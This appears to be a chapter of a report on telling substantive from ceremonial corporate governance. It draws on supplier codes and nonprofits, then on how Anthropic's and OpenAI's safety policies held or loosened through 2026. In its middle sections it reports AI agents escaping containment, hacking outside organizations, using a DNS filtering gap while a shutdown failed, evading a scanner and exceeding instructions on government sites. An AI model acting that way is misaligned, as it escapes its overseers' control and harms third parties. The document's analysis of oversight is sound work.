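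These findings conflict less than the theories do. In the Indonesian factories where codes seemed to help, a union could cite the codes' standards and had the power to make trouble for the factory. The shareholders who welcomed an incentive plan, by contrast, could not easily see that the board was not using it. A promise is therefore more likely to bind a company if it is specific, if outsiders can tell when the company breaks it, and if some of them can penalize the company for doing so. The company must also leave the promise in place long enough for it to bind, which several AI developers did not do with their pledges to pause development. The evidence that promises become binding this way is suggestive at best, since the case for aspirational talk is largely theoretical and the factory studies are correlational.

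### Measurement and the loss of the mission

Organizations find measurable demands harder to ignore. Egels-Zandén reviews research suggesting that general guidelines usually have little effect on practice, required procedures have a partial effect, and demands for a particular result have the most. Supplier codes fit this pattern. A study of 23 suppliers in Africa, South America and Asia found that codes brought some improvement in wages, hours and safety, but little or none in freedom of association or discrimination, which are harder for auditors to check. The study relied on people's memories of earlier conditions, so its evidence is weaker than that of the toy factory research.

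American law schools show how strongly a measure can bind. Many disliked the *U.S. News* rankings but could not ignore them, because applicants and employers used them. Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland found in *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009) that the rankings changed how administrators thought and acted. Some schools moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programs, whose students the ranking formula did not count at the time, so a school's rank could rise without any improvement in its teaching.

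There is good evidence that measurement changes behavior, but much less that it serves the purpose behind the measure. At one international charity, accounting began as a ritual, came to be used in practice, and then displaced the charity's mission. Practice now matched policy but no longer served the charity's goals, a problem known as means–ends decoupling. Suppose, for example, that a charity reports the cost of each well it drills. While nobody uses the figure, its engineers drill where villages most need water. Once the figure decides which regional office gets more money, the engineers have a reason to drill where the ground is soft and wells are cheaper. An auditor would probably still be satisfied, because the accounts would be accurate and in use.

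In a 1991 study, Jeremy Dent described a railway where accounting similarly went from ceremonial to influential. The railway's managers had seen it as a public service run by people who knew about trains, with accounting playing a small part. New business managers began to talk in terms of markets and profit, and accounting gradually changed what senior managers thought the railway was for. This was a loss if the railway existed to serve the public regardless of profit, but a government that wanted it to cost taxpayers less could call it a success. Whether we judge that a structure has displaced the mission therefore depends on whose account of the mission we accept, and the people who lost the argument may no longer be there to give theirs.

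Nonprofits are especially exposed to this problem because their results are hard to measure and their funders want evidence of good management. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) draws on interviews with the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first, often because a funder required one. Some did not put the plan into practice. At others, planning became a normal part of the work but could remain only weakly connected to the organization's purpose. A funder who asked only whether staff used the plan would not have noticed when that connection was weak.

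## When AI companies' safety rules held and when they gave way

Whether a safety rule binds a company is easiest to judge when following it means doing something the company would rather avoid, such as delaying a product, leaving equipment idle or slowing research. Anthropic and OpenAI have faced several such cases since 2025, although most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

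Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It required protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

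Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025, treating the threshold as crossed without proof that any of them had crossed it. Anthropic (2026) later explained that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous.

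Anthropic says it developed better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, to comply with its ASL-3 standard. This is plausible because the company wrote the rule before it had a model the rule applied to, and it has not pointed to any accident that prompted the work. It might have built the classifiers anyway, since some other companies have similar ones, but Anthropic thinks its policy encouraged those companies too.

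Anthropic describes the cost of the protections as reasonable, though Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, has stressed how much effort they took. The episode is therefore good evidence that the rule could get a company to do substantial work, but it doesn't show that the rule could have stopped a launch if that work had failed.

The security half of the standard also became easier to meet that month. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company revised the policy on May 14, 2025, so that ASL-3 no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" explicitly. Anthropic argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model, and that the weapons risk came mostly from large numbers of users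 getting past the safeguards. That may be right, but when a company narrows a requirement in the month it takes effect, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the original one.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

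Reports differ on what the Preparedness Framework then required. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported a stronger commitment, to pause development once a model reached the threshold. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue, which fits the rule as Axios described it. By Fortune's account, OpenAI stopped only part of the work it had promised to stop, though it could reply that it had never established that Astra had reached the threshold.

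OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller experiments. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

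The rule about Critical models explains OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, but the July break-in at Hugging Face explains much of the rest of the slowdown. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. No threshold in its framework had triggered a pause before the agents got out. Immediately after the break-in, weeks before it reached its conclusion about Astra, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its announcement lists the incident first.

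OpenAI also extended its monitoring after the break-in. Until then it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. The New York Times reported that two employees had warned executives about monitoring during tests months earlier, without result. The escape seems to have persuaded executives where the warning had not, though models had also become more capable in the meantime, which might have changed their minds without any break-in.

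OpenAI was under other pressure too. By August 10, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. At some point, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about the speed of development, Pacing the Frontier. Nobody outside the company can say how much either contributed.

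It is also unclear how much the August measures cost or delayed OpenAI. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. Astra was on the market by September 11, no more than five weeks after the August 7 announcement. The delay did not drive customers away. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Astra was then so heavily used that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

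Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimated that it took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. If those models used 30 of every 100 units of OpenAI's total computing power, monitoring would take another 6. As with the company's earlier pledge to its superalignment team, the percentage means little without its base. But a continuing expense is in one way better evidence than a short pause, because the company has to keep spending after the press has lost interest. Outsiders would need access to OpenAI's records to check that it does.

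Anthropic did not join the pause. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's admission that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations.

### The September pause and the shelved model

On September 20, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to the company's account, reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours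 until somebody stopped it by hand.

A month earlier, OpenAI had said that when monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was of that kind, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours. That gap between policy and practice looks more like the failure of a real safeguard than evidence of a ceremonial one, because the monitor worked and OpenAI accepted major disruption to its own work in response. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until October 1. It also abandoned the training of the model involved and planned to start again.

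KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided on the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. No published capability threshold required the pause, so the obvious explanation is the agents' behavior, though the timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to bad publicity. But OpenAI later dated the pause from September 20. If that is correct, the company stopped training five days before the disclosures, and the publicity they caused cannot be the reason.

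By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without an internet connection, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). A job stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, and OpenAI could also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic shutdown had failed on September 20, so a fast way to stop a job on command is a useful backup.

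OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, it said it was delaying the model because of concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

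Of all OpenAI's decisions that autumn, this one comes closest to a safety review that stopped a launch. The company had a commercial reason to release the model, and its researchers' findings seem to have outweighed it. Nothing suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra had broken into anything. However, the decision is poor evidence for the published framework, whose thresholds concern dangerous capabilities rather than a model's tendency to ignore limits. Jain did not say publicly what standard the model had to meet, so outsiders can't check whether the next model met it. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the whole industry was under pressure to slow down. A company in that position has less to lose from a delay and may even gain from it.

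### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

The same day, OpenAI published guidelines for making a safety argument before it starts or continues a major run of reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an "aspirational north star". Bu's Chinese summary for the news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), sets out the procedure:

- The training team writes a document on how it has trained the model to behave, contained it and monitored it.
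- Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it.
- Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.

The veto is a large change on paper, because a single reviewer could now stop a training run. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot delay a release under Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 30 percent chance of objecting to a dangerous run. The chance of stopping it is 66 percent if any one of them can veto it, compared with 22 percent if two have to agree. Real reviewers are not independent, because they read the same documents and feel the same pressure to keep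 up with rivals, so the advantage of a single-reviewer veto is probably smaller.

The automatic stop might not have helped on September 20, when a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes but the model kept running. A rule that stops the run unless someone confirms that the alert was a false alarm would be safer than one that waits for an acknowledgment.

The dissenting report depends on staff who feel able to dissent. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the safety cases program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak as they used to. They are describing their own dismissals, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for them. Even so, whoever is asked to find flaws in a vice president's training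 run will probably have heard about the dismissals.

All of these guidelines came after the summer's incidents. OpenAI was still implementing them when it published them, and said they would change. It is too early to know whether a reviewer would veto a run the company badly wanted.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Both companies have also loosened rules before they had to give up anything to follow them. The December 2023 version of OpenAI's framework let the company release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and keep developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. These limits did not depend on what competitors did.

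The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

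The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a criminal can get the same help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal prevents little harm and inconveniences honest users. But if OpenAI's model is easier to use or more capable, lowering its safeguards gives the criminal more help than the rival's model would.

The argument is much weaker for models that act on their own, because one company's escaped agent does not make another's less harmful. Suppose two developers each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of a disastrous escape. Together they create a risk of about 2 percent, and either can remove about half of it by being careful, whatever the other does. The condition about overall risk ought to stop OpenAI from using the clause here, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

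Staying more protective than the rival is also a low standard if the rival is careless. If the rival's safeguards blocked 60 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocked 99 percent, OpenAI could let its own fall to 65 percent and still meet the standard. The requirement to acknowledge the change is more useful, because it should let outsiders see when the company has relied on the exception.

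### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Part of what the company had promised to do on its own became a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
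|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not adequate | Do not train or deploy | Publish the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it |
| Careless rivals | An exception that allowed lower safeguards | The normal assumption, with delay promised only in two situations |
| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the industry |
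| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do an entry-level remote researcher's job | A model that can compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Publication | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither situation covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is what Anthropic says it is preparing for. In April 2026, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which does not commit it to pausing.

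Anthropic's policy had been loosening for some time. GovAI traces the exception for careless rivals to the 2023 version, which reserved it for an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below.

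### The argument over the change

Anthropic's main defense is that safety is a collective action problem, in which each company would be better off if all were careful but loses by being careful alone. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company also said that some safeguards it had envisaged for later models might be impossible without government help. It cited the research organization RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A promise to wait for such security could therefore mean stopping indefinitely.

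OpenAI's August pause is some evidence that a company can pause without falling behind, since a few weeks later OpenAI had more demand than it could serve. But that pause lasted two weeks, and Anthropic was worried about one that might last years. A collective pause also carries legal risk. Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman discussed coordinating one with rival laboratories in September. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Anthropic's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

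Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise before keeping it required any sacrifice. Defenders can say this was the right time, because a company that rewrites a rule during a launch has an obvious motive. Critics can answer that the old policy already had an exception for cases where rivals were careless, so Anthropic could have waited until it needed the exception and then shown publicly that the conditions applied.

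The other defense is that removing the penalty for declaring that a model has crossed a high threshold makes it easier for a company to admit the danger. Under the old rule, that declaration could mean enormous expense or a halt to development. The company made the decision itself, often on ambiguous evidence, so it had a reason to conclude that the threshold was still some way off.

Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 nevertheless both treated a threshold as crossed when they could not rule it out. The consequences turned out to be bearable in each case, so companies may still avoid finding that a threshold has been crossed when the consequences would be ruinous. Anthropic could have addressed that risk with a different reform, keeping the consequence but letting someone with no stake in the launch decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

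Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at GovAI, initially opposed the change but viewed it more favorably after studying it. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also pointed out that Anthropic was not lowering any existing safeguard and had promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards where the cost was similar.

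Their approval came with serious reservations. The old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and they thought the new policy made such a release more likely. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, in a way that a published report would not. They suggested the company could at least have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before deploying its most capable models. They also argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

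GovAI describes critics who feel misled by Anthropic. Many people had understood the company's promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Some critics now say the company made its commitment sound firmer than it was, while others say it was firmer than Anthropic now suggests. The text partly supports both views. Anthropic's changelog still describes "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, but the footnotes contained an exception.

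Nobody has shown that Anthropic released a model in violation of its old promise, so it is more accurate to say that the company withdrew the promise than that it broke it. The difference may not matter much to an employee who joined because of the promise, or to a legislator who thought the industry could restrain itself. They were relying on the promise to hold when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it because it thought that situation was likely.

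### Goals and Risk Reports in place of a promise

A company can reduce policy–practice decoupling by doing more or by promising less. If it promises ten safeguards and builds six, it can close the gap by cutting the promise to six, without making anyone safer. We could count Anthropic's new policy as an improvement only if we found that publication led the company to do something it would not have done under the old one.

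The Frontier Safety Roadmap could do that in principle. It lists goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. Anthropic hopes that announcing a goal will make it harder for other parts of the company to put off the work. It calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", grades its own progress, and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it missed it. But an unmet goal does not delay a model, whereas the ASL-3 work, which Anthropic offers as proof that its policy was effective, was required for launch.

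Risk Reports preserve more of the old standard. In each one, Anthropic must say whether it has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations to the industry and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding safeguards. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Outsiders could therefore learn that the company was falling short of its own idea of safety. The old policy gave it a reason to hide such a shortfall.

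Some of these new promises have already changed. In February, Anthropic said it would give the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. By July, the promise covered only "at least 200" employees. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Between February and July, it also strengthened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust call for an outside review.

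On balance, the rewrite removed the standard for when the company must stop, but it requires the company to explain its decisions more fully. That is worse than the old promise if the company would have kept it, but better if the company would have quietly ignored it, and nobody knows which it would have done. The board and the trust must both approve any Risk Report that justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals are no safer. If either refuses, the policy will have stopped something that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer wanted to do.

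## Signs that tell substantive from ceremonial governance

A marker is an observable fact that is more likely under substantive than under ceremonial governance, or the reverse. The further apart the two likelihoods are, the more useful the marker is. If Anthropic's board or its trust refused to approve a Risk Report, outsiders would learn a lot about whether the policy constrains the company. The clause that allows them to refuse is much weaker evidence, because a company could write such a clause without expecting anyone to use it.

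Practices that are riskier for a careless company than for a careful one often help distinguish substantive from ceremonial governance. Letting an outside assessor read every test log takes some of a careful company's staff time, but it could badly damage a careless company's reputation, so careless companies will do it less often. A charter takes either company a few hours of a lawyer's time, so both will have one.

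### Working out what a marker is worth

A standard rule of probability puts this in numbers:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely we think substantive governance is, compared with ceremonial governance, before we see the marker. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the marker at a company with substantive governance, divided by the chance of seeing it at one with ceremonial governance. The numbers in this table are invented.

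| Marker | Chance if substantive | Chance if ceremonial | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published charter | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Documented costly halt | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.74 |

Someone who starts with even odds that governance is substantive should raise the probability to 51 percent after finding a charter, or to 86 percent after finding a documented halt instead. The halt is not conclusive, since a skeptic who started at 10 percent would reach only 40 percent.

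A marker's absence has its own likelihood ratio. Most substantive companies in the example have no documented halt, so not finding one lowers the chance that a company is substantive only from 50 to 42 percent. A missing charter lowers it from 50 to 33 percent. As with grievance procedures, a structure that nearly every company has is informative mainly when it is missing.

The ratios of several markers can be multiplied together only if the markers are independent of each other among companies of the same kind. If we find a press report of a halt and then board minutes about the same halt, multiplying six by six gives odds of 36 to 1, although we have learned about only one event. If we find a second halt, we have to ask how likely it was given the first. Its probability might be 0.5 at a substantive company that had already halted once and 0.25 at a ceremonial one, perhaps because the same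 bad publicity caused both halts. The second halt would then double the odds from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026, its pause in September and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra all came within two months, under much the same public pressure, so they should count for less than three unrelated decisions would.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies, and doing so would require first knowing which companies' governance is ceremonial. The formula is still useful because it makes people ask what they would expect to see at a company of the other kind.

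### A test for symbolic ethics offices

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, proposed a way for outsiders to judge whether an AI company's ethics office is merely symbolic. They define "ethics" broadly enough to include deciding which risks are acceptable, so the test also covers safety bodies. They set motives aside and ask whether the office has power. Following a 1971 theory by the organization researcher David Hickson and colleagues, they hold that an office has power if it meets three conditions:

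- It copes with uncertainty that affects the rest of the organization, such as how regulators will react to a new system.
- The organization could not easily replace it.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with other units' work and that the organization's main business would quickly suffer if it stopped.

Biddle and colleagues cite Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council as an example of a symbolic office. Google announced the council on March 26, 2019, and dissolved it nine days later after criticism of its membership. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and make recommendations that Google's research teams could ignore. Biddle and colleagues are probably right that the council would have changed little, but it closed so soon that this can only be predicted from its design.

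Centrality is the most useful condition because outsiders can sometimes observe it. If a company closes its ethics office and carries on as before, the office was not central. By this standard, OpenAI's Preparedness team might not have been central, if OpenAI did disband it, which the company denies. But The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives another reading, in which a centralized risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and dividing its work among other teams might make that work more effective. To tell which happened at OpenAI, an outsider would need to know who does the tests now and whether anyone has to wait for the results.

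Biddle and colleagues claim that power is both necessary and sufficient for an office to be more than symbolic. Neither part of this claim quite holds if governance is substantive only when it changes decisions. An office might, for example, prepare the safety documents a regulator requires before each release. It deals with regulatory uncertainty, its specialists are hard to replace, and no model can be released without its paperwork. It meets all three conditions for power, yet it could approve everything it receives. The conditions measure how much a company depends on an office, not how much the office changes what the company does.

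Governance doesn't strictly need power to be substantive either. Biddle and colleagues consider an office that only puts up flyers about social responsibility, and suppose the flyers lead some researchers to think about harms they would have missed. They accept that this could happen but still call the office performative. Yet if a researcher changes a design because of a flyer, the office has changed a decision, even though the company could close it without noticing a difference.

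They also describe three kinds of office that have power but still fall short. An under-resourced office cannot keep up with a large company. A selectively committed office enforces its principles except when that is inconvenient, such as when a deadline is close. A co-opted office does some good but also uses its power to help hide misconduct. Selective commitment is particularly hard to detect from outside because most of the office's record is genuine. For example, a company could publish 20 sound reviews without mentioning one that it skipped.

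Investigators apply the test by asking 22 questions about whether the office is genuine, whether it has power, and what it can monitor. The best questions are whether the office may refuse a project, whether it ever has, and whether other units consistently obey it. The US Justice Department asks companies very similar questions about their compliance staff.

Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics office owes the public answers, so silence is a reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof. Silence is often weak evidence, because lawyers tell companies facing lawsuits or subpoenas to say little, however good their safety offices are. If 70 percent of substantive companies and 90 percent of ceremonial ones refuse to answer, a refusal multiplies the odds that a company's governance is substantive by 0.78, while an answer multiplies them by three. An answer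 deserves that much weight only if it contains facts that somebody can check, since a press office can write a thoughtful reply about an ethics office that does nothing.

### Ten candidate markers

| Marker | What to look for | Who can see it | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed or delayed | A named model, what the review found, what changed and what it cost | Staff, and customers who expected the model by a certain date | Credit the review with a delay that engineering problems caused |
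| Power to stop work | Who can refuse, who can overrule them, and whether either has happened | Anyone, if the company publishes its rules | Grant a veto over matters that never arise |
| Review dates set before launch dates | Enough time between the final results and the launch to repair a serious fault | Staff and outside testers | Test an early version and release a different one |
| Staff and computing budget | Amounts delivered against amounts promised | Finance staff and auditors | Relabel ordinary product work as safety work |
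| Reporting line and job protection | Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the reviewers | Staff, and the public in the case of directors | Abolish a protected post in a reorganization |
| Recorded exceptions | A log with dates, reasons and the names of those who approved | Staff and auditors | Record only trivial lapses |
| Who may rewrite the rule, and how often | Whose consent a change needs, and whether it comes just before the rule would apply | Anyone, if there is a change log | Reinterpret the rule without rewriting it |
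| Outside verification with full access | Assessors who choose what to inspect, talk to staff alone and publish freely | The assessors | Give wide access to unimportant systems |
| Consequences for breach | A penalty for somebody senior | Staff, and the public if a case reaches court | Punish a junior employee |
| Disclosure of failures | Failures that outsiders would not have discovered | Anyone | Disclose many small failures and omit a large one |

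### Decisions, vetoes and dates

A changed decision, such as a delayed release, is the sign closest to the definition of substantive governance, so it should carry the most weight. But it is hard to establish that the review caused the change. A schedule from before the review, or a product manager's message arguing against the delay, would be good evidence, while a later press release would be poor evidence because the company can choose which reason to give. There is no good evidence yet on whether AI developers that delay more models cause less harm.

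Companies can easily grant the power to stop work on paper, so its absence is a more telling sign than its presence. Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies' frameworks often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would strengthen the group, but leadership also appoints its members for one-year terms. A veto means little unless its holders are secure in their posts, because an executive who could not overrule them could wait a few months and replace them.

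The support for looking at dates comes mostly from insiders, whose accounts are strongest on schedule pressure. Dates are also likely to matter because an early review makes it easier to say no. If a serious fault takes four weeks to repair, a company that gets its final results six weeks before launch can fix the fault without delaying the launch, while one that gets them a week before faces a three-week delay. However, the early review has to cover the model that the company will actually release, since later training can change what a model does.

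### Budgets and jobs

Outsiders can check a budget promise only if the company states the base and the schedule, which OpenAI did not do for its superalignment team. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish figures for the support it gives its Safety and Security Committee, so that outsiders could track them over time. Spending is only a moderately good marker of substantive governance, because a company can spend generously on useless tests. A very small budget is more informative, because two people cannot properly review a company that releases a model every few weeks, whatever powers they have.

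Protection from dismissal matters because people who object to a launch often depend on the people who want it. Research on retaliation shows that employees have good reason to fear it, but does not compare protected safety reviewers with unprotected ones. A company can get around formal protection by closing a reviewer's department, which doesn't break a promise never to dismiss reviewers for dissent. Outsiders should therefore also ask what happened to the people on disbanded safety teams.

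### Exceptions and changes to the rules

A few recorded exceptions are a better sign of substantive governance than none. People will sometimes break a rule they apply hundreds of times, so an empty log suggests that nobody is keeping it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy and published four shortfalls. One set of evaluations was three days late. Staff had replaced the autonomy tests specified in the policy, which on one reading they should have amended first. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting a model to do its best, and the evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the required safety margin.

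The three-day delay is easy for a company to admit. The missing techniques are more serious, because a model that testers have not pushed hard will look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations partly by extending the evaluation interval from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The change may well have improved the tests, but it also relaxed the deadline the company had missed.

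How often a company rewrites its rules is weak evidence by itself, because rules can become empty if nobody updates them or if executives soften them every few months. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had gone 17 months without an update by September 2026, and Not For Private Gain noted that the framework still did not reflect the company's restructuring.

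The timing of a change is more informative. OpenAI had planned to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing text did not specify safeguards for such models. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026, that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the update was still not ready. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards instead of following standards written in advance. In OpenAI's favor, it announced the finding even though a lower rating would have been more convenient.

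Another sign is whether a company needs anyone else's consent to change its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy, while granting that people easily got the impression it had bound itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, holds that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, since anyone who had checked who could amend the policy would have known that the promises would last only as long as Anthropic wanted to keep them.

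### Outside checks, penalties and disclosure

OpenAI's assessment pilot shows how much "access" can vary. Sam Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the program OpenAI announced in November 2026 appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI has protocols for a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Restrictions can serve security, because each additional person with access to a model's weights is another person a thief could target, so they do not by themselves make the program ceremonial. A better sign would be whether assessors may publish a list of what they asked for and did not get, which a company with nothing to hide could allow without revealing any secrets.

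Facebook's privacy assessments are the main warning about outside verification, because the assessor tested controls that the company had chosen. There is no evidence yet that such verification makes AI developers safer. Violations at Chinese toy factories fell as the factories were audited more closely, which offers some indirect support, although other things changed at the same time.

Penalties are an ambiguous sign. A company that never punishes a breach probably doesn't take its rules seriously, but one that punishes every breach gives staff a reason to hide them. Some toy buyers dealt with this by punishing suppliers more severely for deception than for the violation itself. Outsiders can therefore look for a case where someone lost a bonus or a job for concealing a problem, and another where someone reported their own mistake and kept both.

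A disclosure is better evidence of candor when the company knew about the problem before outsiders did. OpenAI realized that its models had hacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced the breach in July 2026, and by the time OpenAI went public, it could hardly have kept quiet. Its account that month of a long-running model that evaded a scanner is better evidence, because outsiders would probably never have learned of it otherwise. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits, which also suggests that a disclosed failure should not always count against a company.

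### The committee that has never said no

A committee can approve every model and still have power, because product teams learn what it objects to and can fix problems before review. Suppose a committee has approved all 20 models it reviewed. A powerless committee would always have that record. A strong committee that refused 10 percent of models would have only a 12 percent chance of it, so the record would be strong evidence that the committee is powerless. But if product teams fixed most problems before review, a strong committee might need to refuse only 1 percent of models. It would then have an 82 percent chance of approving all 20, and the record would be almost no evidence either way.

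Substantive governance should affect how teams prepare before a committee meets. If teams respect the committee, early drafts of a launch plan will differ from the one it sees, and engineers will mention the objections they expect in messages to each other. A change in the committee's standards is especially useful evidence. If the committee announces a stricter test in March and teams start running it in April, the committee has influence, even if it hasn't rejected any plans.

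A third possibility is that the engineers are careful and would have fixed the same problems without a committee. The models would be equally safe, but the committee would be ceremonial. An outsider could ask the engineers which fixes they would have skipped if nobody were checking, though they may not know or may overstate how careful they are.

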